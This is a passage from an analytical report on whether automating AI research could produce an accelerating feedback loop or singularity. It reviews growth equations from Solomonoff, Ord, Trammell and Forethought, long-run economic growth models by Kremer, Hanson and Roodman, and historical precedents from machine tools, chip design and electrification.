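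Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave an early mathematical account of the loop. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. Ord simplifies the idea by assuming that AI does all the work of making computers faster. Each doubling in computing speed makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the next ones take one year, six months, three months and so on. Together they take four years, at which point computing speed is infinite, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

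Solomonoff's own equations include the money needed to buy machines for the AI researchers:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

Here c is the size of the research community compared with the original human one, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys compared with the start. R is yearly spending. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The constant 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years when c is 1. The research community becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long.

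Solomonoff warned that an infinite result like this one usually means the equations have stopped being valid. For the 11-year case, he predicted only that the research community would probably grow at least a hundredfold.

The 17-month example from Chan and colleagues leads to the same kind of infinity if it continues past the ninth doubling. All the doublings together, each about 76% as long as the one before, take:

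4.5 months / (1 − 0.76) = about 19 months

In this calculation, the thirtieth doubling takes little more than an hour. If each doubling requires a newly trained model, that is impossible.

### Setting a minimum of three months

Suppose that each round of improvement doubles A and that no round can take less than three months. The first two doublings still take 4.5 and 3.4 months. The third would have taken 2.6 months without that minimum, but it and every later doubling take three. Growth then becomes exponential at 16-fold a year, and progress is never more than 1.5 times as fast as at the start.

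Alternatively, better AI could achieve more in each round. Suppose every round lasts three months and the software available at the start of a round sets the speed of research throughout it. The table shows A as a multiple of its starting level in each case.

| Months from the start | Continuous equation | One doubling a round | Growing gains in three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 2 | 2.1 |
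| 12 | 13 | 8 | 5.2 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 32 | 18 |
| 24 | Infinite since month 19 | 128 | 109 |
| 36 | Infinite | 2,048 | About 330,000 |

With growing gains, A eventually outgrows any exponential, but it is finite at every date because only a finite number of rounds have taken place, each with a finite gain. The delay also slows earlier progress, which first reaches ten times its starting pace in the fourteenth round. That round begins after 39 months, whereas the continuous equation reaches the same pace after about 17 months. This version is pessimistic, however, because it assumes that no discovery speeds up research until the round is over.

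### When growth reaches infinity

Ord works out exactly when a feedback loop produces a singularity. In a continuous equation, the speed of progress depends on the current level of technology, so dA/dt = f(A). The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed. Adding up these times gives the total time to infinity:

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level upwards

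A singularity occurs if this total is finite and f(A) stays above zero throughout. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. In Chan and colleagues' equation, f(A) is A raised to a power, and the total is finite whenever the power exceeds 1. Every self-sustaining acceleration in that equation therefore ends in a singularity.

Other equations can accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. If A grows at a rate f(A) = A × ln A, for example, successive doublings take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The elasticity of f(A) is above 1 at every level of A, so the acceleration sustains itself, but the sum of the doubling times grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord suggests that this equation could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little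 from each other.

Among continuous equations, such cases are rare. They become much more common once improvement happens in rounds. A singularity then requires two things:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, since it allows infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.
- The capability A eventually exceeds every finite level. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

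The first condition is hard to meet because the total time can grow without limit even when each round is shorter than the last. This happens if rounds last 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with round n taking 12/n months and the first ten taking about 35 months. If the first round takes 12 months and each later round instead takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take 24 months. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with an early version of this result, in which a singularity occurs if AI researchers' speed rises with the square of the number of generations so far, but not if it rises in proportion to that number.

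The second condition is much easier to meet. If the rounds shorten fast enough, A can become infinite even if round n adds only 1/n to it. But if round n takes 1/n years, no finite gain per round can produce a singularity.

### Generation time and doubling time

The length of a round is its generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes. The doubling time combines this with the size of the gain:

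doubling time = generation time / log2(A after the round / A before it)

A loop that takes one month and doubles A has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it. Doubling time is therefore useful for comparing the pace of progress, but it cannot show whether a singularity is possible. In the example with growing gains, A rises 19-fold between months 33 and 36, so its doubling time has fallen to about three weeks. The doubling time will keep falling towards zero, even though each new system still takes three months.

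Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. Growth measurements alone are poor evidence of where an acceleration will end. If a system's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a forecaster might fit a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time, but the same data also fit a monthly growth rate that keeps rising by ten percentage points, which would never make capability infinite. Near the border between these two kinds of growth, small measurement errors could switch the prediction from one to the other.

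This undermines any forecast that needs a literal infinity, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects one. A singularity in a model usually means that the model must stop applying before that date. Until then, the equation may still describe progress well, perhaps over an enormous range of capabilities. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year, which is an intelligence explosion in the sense used here.

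Some measures can reach infinity without anything physically impossible happening. If a system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate has only reached 100%. The time horizon that METR measures behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the types of task in the test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently. A forecast of an infinite time horizon therefore does not imply infinite intelligence, and forecasters would still have to show that the tasks cover all of AI research.

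### Training runs and retraining

Training a new model from scratch is the most obvious source of delay. Chan and colleagues report that the largest runs can take three months or more. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that companies would reach this limit around 2027.

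A company can use better software to shorten its training runs. Forethought gives the example of a company whose runs take two months. If training became 30 times more efficient, the company could cut its runs to a third of that length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. During an intelligence explosion, companies would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs, because a model that took months to train might be obsolete by the time it was ready.

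Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this trade-off slows acceleration. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times for the pace of progress to double. With retraining, a sixth doubling is needed to halve the training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In the 17-month example, the pace doubles after only 2.6 efficiency doublings, so an extra one makes more difference. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months.

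This reasoning assumes that training with half the computation takes half as long. If the steps of a training run cannot be shortened that much, the delay is greater.

Forethought also ran simple simulations that begin at full automation, with software already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. In the versions with retraining, half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually training the AI. The simulations measure how long software takes to reach infinity.

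| Doublings of A needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long in these simulations, a much larger delay than the 20% estimate. The delay is larger because the simulations start with long training runs and very fast research, whereas the 20% estimate assumes that companies have gradually shortened their runs as research sped up. A forecaster who expects full automation to arrive suddenly should therefore allow for a longer delay than one who expects it to arrive gradually. Even the simulations with retraining reach infinity, because both calculations let training time fall towards zero, and any minimum training time would prevent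 this.

### Improving a system without retraining it

Companies can also improve an AI system between large training runs, for example by giving it better tools. These improvements take effect almost at once, so Forethought's simulations without retraining suit them.

These loops vary widely in length, according to Ord. An AI agent can redesign the program that organises its own work in seconds, but improving the first stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Each new model could then make more improvements possible.

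Post-training improvements make training time a less strict limit on how fast AI can improve. Progress could come in bursts after each new model, and a company might reach a given level of capability well before its next large training run finishes. How much earlier depends on how far post-training improvements can go, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on that.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

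Adding researchers does not always shorten a round, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

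In the growth equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even with a lambda below 1. Trammell instead proposes a limit on how much research effort can be useful at one time. The limit depends on the available "parallelization technology", which includes tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results, such as software that organises teams of AI agents.

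Such a ceiling could greatly reduce the jump in speed at full automation. At a lambda of 0.7, a thousandfold rise in effort would speed up progress 126-fold without the ceiling, but only fivefold if no more than ten times the original effort could usefully run in parallel. A fivefold speedup is within Forethought's rough guess for the initial jump.

What happens next depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Suppose that a 1% rise in A raises the amount of effort that can work in parallel by m per cent. When the ceiling is what limits research, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m × lambda − beta). This gives three cases that correspond to Trammell's:

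- If m is at least 1, the ceiling rises as fast as the automated workforce, and the usual condition for acceleration applies.
- If m is below 1 but m × lambda exceeds beta, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If m × lambda equals beta, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth is exponential from then on.

With the parameters of the 17-month example, progress accelerates only if m exceeds 0.72. If m is 0.85 and a ceiling limits research from the start, each doubling takes 88% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 35 months instead of 17.

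Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. One is that some calculations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires faster chips or better methods. A company also couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at the same time, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

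The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results. Copies of the same system also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI systems can share their code and results without years of education, and developers may eventually make them more varied than human teams. Automation could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal at first, even if further increases were slow.

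Nobody has measured m for AI research, and historical growth rates cannot be used to determine it because research effort has usually been scarcer than ways to use it. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out a self-sustaining acceleration, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping. Fixing the time separates the limits of working in parallel from the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

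### Ceilings on software

Faster rounds also cannot improve software indefinitely. Ord lists several possible ceilings. The lowest could come from the design of the first fully automated systems, gaps in their training data, or the limits of neural networks. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. An explosion could therefore end far below the highest physically possible level of intelligence.

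Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that, setting aside human constraints, better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or possibly more. That is a trillionfold gain, or about 40 doublings. In the continuous version of the 17-month example, software reaches this limit just before month 19. With one doubling every three months, software takes about ten years to reach it.

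A ceiling that high would have almost no effect on when progress becomes ten times as fast, but a much lower one could keep progress from ever becoming that fast. In the continuous example, A has to rise about 370-fold before its growth rate reaches ten times its starting value. If software could improve only a hundredfold, the growth rate would rise at most sixfold.

Progress would probably slow before reaching a ceiling, so a tenfold speed-up requires a ceiling higher than 370 times A's starting level. Suppose the growth rate in the equation is reduced by the fraction of the ceiling that A has reached, so that it is halved when A is halfway there. In the same example, the growth rate then peaks when A is at 28% of the ceiling. It reaches ten times its starting value only if the ceiling is at least about 3,000 times A's starting level.

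Ord combines a ceiling on capability with a minimum generation time to describe how an explosion might unfold. Progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerates as AI shortens each round. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, assuming that each round still brings the same percentage gain. Capability then levels off near the ceiling. A forecaster who extends the accelerating phase too far will predict later milestones too early, even if the date for full automation is correct.

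## Accelerations in long-run economic growth

Human population growth is the largest precedent that forecasters cite for a research feedback loop. Better technology fed more people, who in turn found more ideas. In several economic models, this loop sped up growth for thousands of years, until people began to have fewer children as they became richer.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the loop from three assumptions. The first is that land is fixed, so each extra person adds less to output than the last:

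output = A × P^(1 − v)

Here A is the level of technology, P is the population and v is land's share of output, which Kremer puts at no more than about a third. Dividing output by P gives income per person of A / P^v.

The second assumption, from the economist Thomas Malthus, is that whenever income rises above a minimum level, the population grows until income falls back to that level. P^v then has to rise in proportion to A, so 1% better technology eventually supports 1/v per cent more people, or 3% more if v is a third.

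The third assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that everyone can use the invention. This is Romer's equation with the whole population as the research workforce. Technology then grows at a rate of g × P, where g is research productivity per person. Together, the assumptions give:

growth rate of population = (g / v) × P

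A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Like Solomonoff's equations, this growth equation reaches infinity in finite time.

Kremer also tried Jones's equation in place of Romer's. In the notation used for AI research, the population's growth rate is then proportional to P^(lambda − beta × v). Growth accelerates if lambda exceeds beta × v, which means the returns to research, r, exceed v. If v is a third, r only has to exceed a third, whereas progress in AI software on fixed compute accelerates only if r exceeds 1. The thresholds differ because doubling the level of technology let eight times as many people live at the same income, while doubling software efficiency lets a company run only twice as many AI researchers. The historical acceleration therefore doesn't show that the returns to AI research exceed 1.

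### Population records and isolated regions

Kremer compared population with its growth rate over 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. In the simplest fit, each additional billion people adds about 0.52 percentage points to yearly population growth. The table compares this rule with some of the data.

| Period | Population at the start | Growth by the rule | Estimated yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
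| 300,000–25,000 BC | 1 million | 0.0005% | 0.0004% |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.002% | 0.0045% |
| 1000–200 BC | 50 million | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1600 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800–1850 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The rule is roughly right across growth rates that differ by a factor of several thousand, but it fails for long periods. Throughout the first millennium AD, the population was larger than it had been between 1000 and 200 BC, yet it grew only a third as fast.

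Isolated regions provide separate evidence. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If all five regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have progressed faster.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
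|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming and cities, while Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out. Kremer calculates that the probability of five regions falling into this order by chance is 1 in 120.

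This comparison is a useful check on the world data because it doesn't depend on the rapid growth of the twentieth century. But it has only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. For example, more than half of Australia is inhospitable desert. The simplest version of the model also gets the magnitudes wrong. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density. The match also required population to have an effect on growth more than six times as strong as in the world data.

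### History as a series of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes economic history as long periods of growth at a roughly constant rate, with occasional shifts to a much faster rate, rather than as continuous acceleration. Hanson fitted this pattern to estimates of total world output since two million BC.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output it added | Speed-up over the previous mode |
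|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | About 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 | About 140-fold |

The date for industry is late because the transition is slow. When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years, which in the fit is a stage on the way to a doubling time of 6.3 years.

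Such jumps may occur because a faster growth mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. People in a larger economy might also make more attempts to find one. In either case, growth could stay steady until the next jump.

To predict the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The narrow range is misleading because only two of the speed-ups come from economic transitions. The third compares foraging with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.

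The timing of the next growth mode is even less certain. If industry added as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using brain growth as the guide gives 2072, and another way of counting doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120. A different equation fits the data almost equally well but splits the industrial era into two modes. It puts the next transition anywhere from 1963 to 2162, and the new mode's doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

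Hanson's estimates also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message announcing an early version of his paper, he estimated a transition within about 50 years to a doubling time of one month to four years. In a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a transition within the next century to a doubling time measured in days.

Hanson also checked what the preferred equation would have predicted from data up to 1900. The estimated industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years, but the predicted transition moved from 2020 to 2060. This check compares the model's estimates with each other, so it tests consistency more than accuracy, but it suggests that dates are harder to estimate than growth rates.

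A new growth mode might be visible in advance as a small part of the economy that already grows at the new rate. For instance, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. At that time, world output took about a century to double. The fast-growing stock of AI computing power is an obvious candidate today. But Hanson cautions that fast-growing activities almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them.

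### Roodman's random growth model

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to continuous acceleration but added chance events such as plagues and lucky inventions. The model covers world output, Y, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In simplified form:

growth rate of Y = c × Y^B + d + random shocks

The constant c sets the speed of growth, d allows for steady losses such as forgotten knowledge, and B measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, and without losses or shocks, each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. The corresponding figure for software efficiency in the 17-month example is 76%.

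Roodman used the fitted model to simulate many alternative histories. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), describes 20 of them. In one, output becomes infinite by 3000 BC, while in others it is still finite in AD 5000. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

When Roodman's model starts from output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range covers only uncertainty about the median, not the full spread of possible outcomes. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about one in 10^69. Like Ord, Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, but sees it as a sign that the economy may be unstable. In another version of the model, economic activity uses up natural resources and the explosion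 turns into a collapse.

The model fits the data well overall, but its errors fall into two long runs. When Roodman predicted each observation using only earlier data, output was far above the middle of the predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and it has been below the middle since 1960. If the model were right, its errors would not stay on one side for decades.

### Why the loop broke and how AI could restore it

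In Kremer's model, the loop eventually weakens because technology improves faster than the population can grow, which raises income per person. As incomes rise, people at first have more surviving children, but at higher incomes they have fewer, perhaps because their time becomes more valuable or because they spend more on educating each child. Demographers call this change the demographic transition.

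World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. The average number of births per woman fell from about five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. Technology kept improving but no longer produced more potential inventors. In Jones's equation, progress cannot continue at a constant rate, let alone accelerate, if the research workforce stops growing.

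AI could restore the link because companies can turn output directly into workers by buying chips and running AI systems on them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when this would make the whole economy accelerate. Suppose that AI can replace human labour, and that 1% more of every machine and AI worker raises output by b per cent. Growth accelerates if:

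b + r > 1

Economists usually set b at 1, because doubling the number of factories and workers should double output. Any positive r is then enough. Bloom and colleagues found an r of 0.32 for the American economy, and at that value b only has to exceed 0.68.

This condition is much easier to meet than an r above 1, because the loop also includes producing more chips and machines. But the loop would run no faster than companies could build factories, power plants and data centres.

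The population analogy fits some models of AI research closely. Ord points out that if A measures only efficiency, these models describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI workers grows but their intelligence doesn't, as with Kremer's inventors. He regards this as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent.

The loop would run faster with AI workers than with people because their number could grow more quickly. A company can copy a trained system at once, whereas a child takes many years to become a productive adult, and human populations have rarely grown by more than about 3% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware matching one worker would cost about $15,000 if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year even without technical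 progress. The $15,000 figure depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation the brain performs.

The analogy is weaker in one respect, because each new person brought somewhat different experience to the search for ideas, while copies of one AI system may repeat each other's work.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a reply from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects that these forecasts depend on a knife-edge assumption. If doubling all machines and AI workers slightly less than doubles output, diminishing returns eventually set in. This objection is fair for a model without technical progress, but weaker when technology also improves, because growth can then be explosive even with b well below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, partly because of regulation and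 scarce inputs such as land and energy.

### Weak data and rival readings

The early figures are very uncertain. Roodman cites error margins of 100% for world population in 10,000 BC, 75% in AD 1 and 25% in 1700. Published estimates mostly agree, but largely because later authors copied or adjusted earlier ones. Kremer and Roodman use the same source for most of the period before 1900, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

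Data on early output add little. Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming income rose and fell with population. As a result, income in the series falls after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe.

A few recent observations also dominate the fits. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, population explained 62% of the variation in growth, down from 92%. The results depend on the statistical method too. Kremer found that population growth rose roughly in proportion to population, but Roodman's method applied to similar data implies that it rose roughly in proportion to the square root of population.

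Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the main alternative to continuous acceleration, which is that the Industrial Revolution introduced a fundamentally new kind of growth. The sustained high output in Roodman's nineteenth-century data supports this view. Kremer's tests show no break in 1800 in the full data, but they can show one if the data stop in 1960.

But growth had already sped up before industry spread. Farming populations grew much faster than foraging ones, and Kremer finds the link between population and growth in India by 1600 and in China by 1750. The record therefore supports more than one acceleration, but not a smooth curve that could be extrapolated to predict the next one.

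### Whether the pattern can give a date

Projections of continuous acceleration have a poor record on dates. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population data. They projected an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke, but population growth began to slow within a decade. A similar curve that Hanson fitted to world output reached infinity in 2004. Extending the data in Roodman's model from 2000 to 2019 makes its median date 16 years later, 2047 instead of 2031.

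Errors in the ancient data aren't the main reason. When Roodman raised or lowered all the figures in line with their error margins, the median moved only to 2043 or 2050. A larger problem is that the model projects from the size of the economy and ignores how fast it has recently grown. Without losses or shocks, the time left before infinity is:

years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.6% a year. At that rate, with a B of 0.55, output would become infinite about 50 years later, around 2069. For that to happen in 2047, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5% a year. The recent figures don't fit Hanson's equation well either, since it has the doubling time falling from 15 years toward 6.3, and the actual doubling time was 19 years.

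Kremer's model is even more sensitive to its starting point. With the values that match the Old World's density in 1500, a starting population 10% larger would make the model reach infinity about a thousand years earlier. A model this sensitive cannot predict a date to within a decade.

The long record is evidence against assuming that growth must stay near its recent rate. Trammell and Korinek note that steady growth has lasted about two centuries in industrial countries and is "not a fact of nature". Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* adds that people who trust none of the models should still give some probability to another large acceleration, because growth has risen so much before. That probability is for the whole economy, and full automation of AI research could come years earlier. None of these models includes a measure of AI's abilities that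 could be used to predict when.

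## Machine tools, computer chips and electric power as precedents

World output and population reflect thousands of technologies at once. We can use the history of a single technology to answer narrower questions about feedback: whether the technology helped make its successor, how much of that work it took over, whether progress then sped up, and how long the gains took to arrive.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions by their effect on productivity. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were still adopting it. The dynamo, or electric generator, was a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The microscope made research itself more efficient. In a later version of the study, Baily, Kane and colleagues (2026) find suggestive evidence that generative AI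 is like both the dynamo and the microscope. But a microscope mostly speeds up biology, and it would create a feedback loop only if it also helped people build better microscopes.

### Machine tools and compilers

Machine tools such as lathes cut metal into precise parts, including parts for other machine tools. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes in which a long screw moved the cutting tool along the workpiece as it turned. Such a lathe could cut the screw for another lathe.

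But the new screw inherited the old one's errors, so copying alone would never have made lathes more accurate. Engineers had to find ways to correct them, often by hand. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, promoted a method of making flat surfaces in which a worker scraped three metal plates until every pair matched. Machines took over much of the cutting, but people still worked out what to improve.

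Machine tools also improved through a feedback loop with steam engines. In the 1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore cylinders accurately enough for James Watt's steam engines, and steam engines later drove machine tools. This is a small historical version of the network of sectors that Davidson and colleagues model. No single measure captures progress in machine tools, so it is hard to tell whether it accelerated, but it was slow compared with progress in software. In 1952, about 150 years after Maudslay's lathes, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a milling machine that followed coded instructions instead of a worker's hand.

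Compilers have a much faster loop. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Since the early 1960s, programmers have written compilers that can translate their own code. Suppose they improve such a compiler so that every program it translates runs 10% faster. They translate the new compiler with the old one, then use the result to translate the new compiler again, which makes the compiler itself run 10% faster too. A third translation normally produces exactly the same program as the second, and some developers use this as a check for errors.

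The loop therefore stops after one round, even though each round may take only minutes. A faster compiler saves programmers some waiting, but they still have to devise the next improvement. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated, half in jest, that compiler advances doubled the speed of programs only every 18 years. By then, compilers had automated nearly all the translation that programmers once did by hand. Fully automating one task is thus very different from automating the research that improves the technology.

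### Computers that help to design chips

Computers have taken over a larger and more varied share of the work on their successors. Engineers drew the layout of Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971 with 2,300 transistors, largely by hand. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor has 208 billion transistors, too many to draw by hand. Engineers now describe what a circuit should do, and software turns the description into logic gates, places and connects them, and simulates the result before manufacturing.

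Yet progress did not accelerate. The number of transistors doubled about 26 times between those two processors, or once every two years. In 1965, Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, expected a doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping up the pace eventually took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Better design software offset some of the rising difficulty, but companies still needed more researchers.

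The tools did not keep up with the chips, either. In the 1990s the industry consortium SEMATECH estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58% a year, while the number one designer could handle was growing by only 21%. To design every part from scratch, companies would have had to grow their design teams by about 31% a year. They often reused existing blocks of circuitry instead.

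The growth equation can show how a real feedback loop produces steady progress. Suppose that research effort combines human labour, L, with the help of computers, whose quality is A:

E = L^(1 − s) × A^s

Here s is the weight of computers in the research. If human labour grows at a rate n, technology eventually grows at a rate of:

g = r × (1 − s) × n / (1 − s × r)

This steady rate exists only if s × r is below 1, because above 1 progress accelerates by itself. In this model, half a century of steady progress means computers did too little of the research for the loop to sustain itself.

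They may still have been close to the threshold. The estimate of about 7 for the r of computing hardware attributes the computers' contribution to people. If s were 0.1, the true r would be only about 4.4, and progress would start to accelerate by itself once s passed 0.23. These values are illustrative, and the equation assumes that computers can replace people fairly easily. If people are hard to replace in some design tasks, the share has to be higher. But the example shows why steady progress under partial automation is weak evidence about what happens under much greater automation.

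Attempts to lay out chips with AI illustrate both the loop and how hard it is to measure. In 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours. They judged its layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months to produce. Google used the method on its own AI chips, which it then used to train further AI systems.

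Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that an older algorithm and commercial software often did better. The Google team replied that the test was unfair because Kahng's group had not trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. Outsiders could not easily check the original result because the Google chips were confidential.

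Even if Google's account is right, the effect on the whole loop is limited. Suppose developing a chip takes 24 months, including two for layout. Finishing the layout instantly would make development only about 9% faster, and manufacturers would still need time to produce the chip.

### Steam engines and electric factories

Steam and electricity usually serve as precedents for the delay between a working technology and large gains from it. Watt's engines were in commercial use by 1776, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's gains came only after 1830, as an IMF essay (2025) recounts. He estimated that steam added at most about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before then, and about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870.

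One reason is that the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy, so even a large improvement in them barely changed the total. The other is that employers had to reorganise production, which for steam meant moving workers into factories.

Electricity followed a similar course. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used it to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's article, reports that in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

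| Year | Electric share of mechanical power in American factories |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Less than 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

The figures for 1919 and 1929 come from *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003). The three figures fit a smooth S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of electric to other power doubled about every five years. Productivity rose less smoothly. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

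David and Wright trace much of this delay to existing factories. A steam engine or waterwheel turned a long shaft, and belts ran from it to all the machines. Replacing a plant that still worked was rarely profitable, so many owners added electric motors to it. Under this "group drive" system, each motor turned a section of shaft that powered several machines. The building and the order of work stayed much the same.

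In the 1920s, when investment was booming, companies built new factories with a separate motor for each machine. They no longer needed heavy shafts overhead, so they could use lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. Workers moved materials less often, and one department could change its equipment without shutting down the rest. Productivity growth rose in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries.

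Electricity also had to become cheaper. Rates fell substantially after about 1914, as utilities built large power stations and regional networks, helped by political changes that freed them from most local regulation. David and Wright also cite the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had little to do with technology but made labour scarce. Real hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited the new factories. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that the same 40-year delay will apply to another technology.

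### Computers in offices

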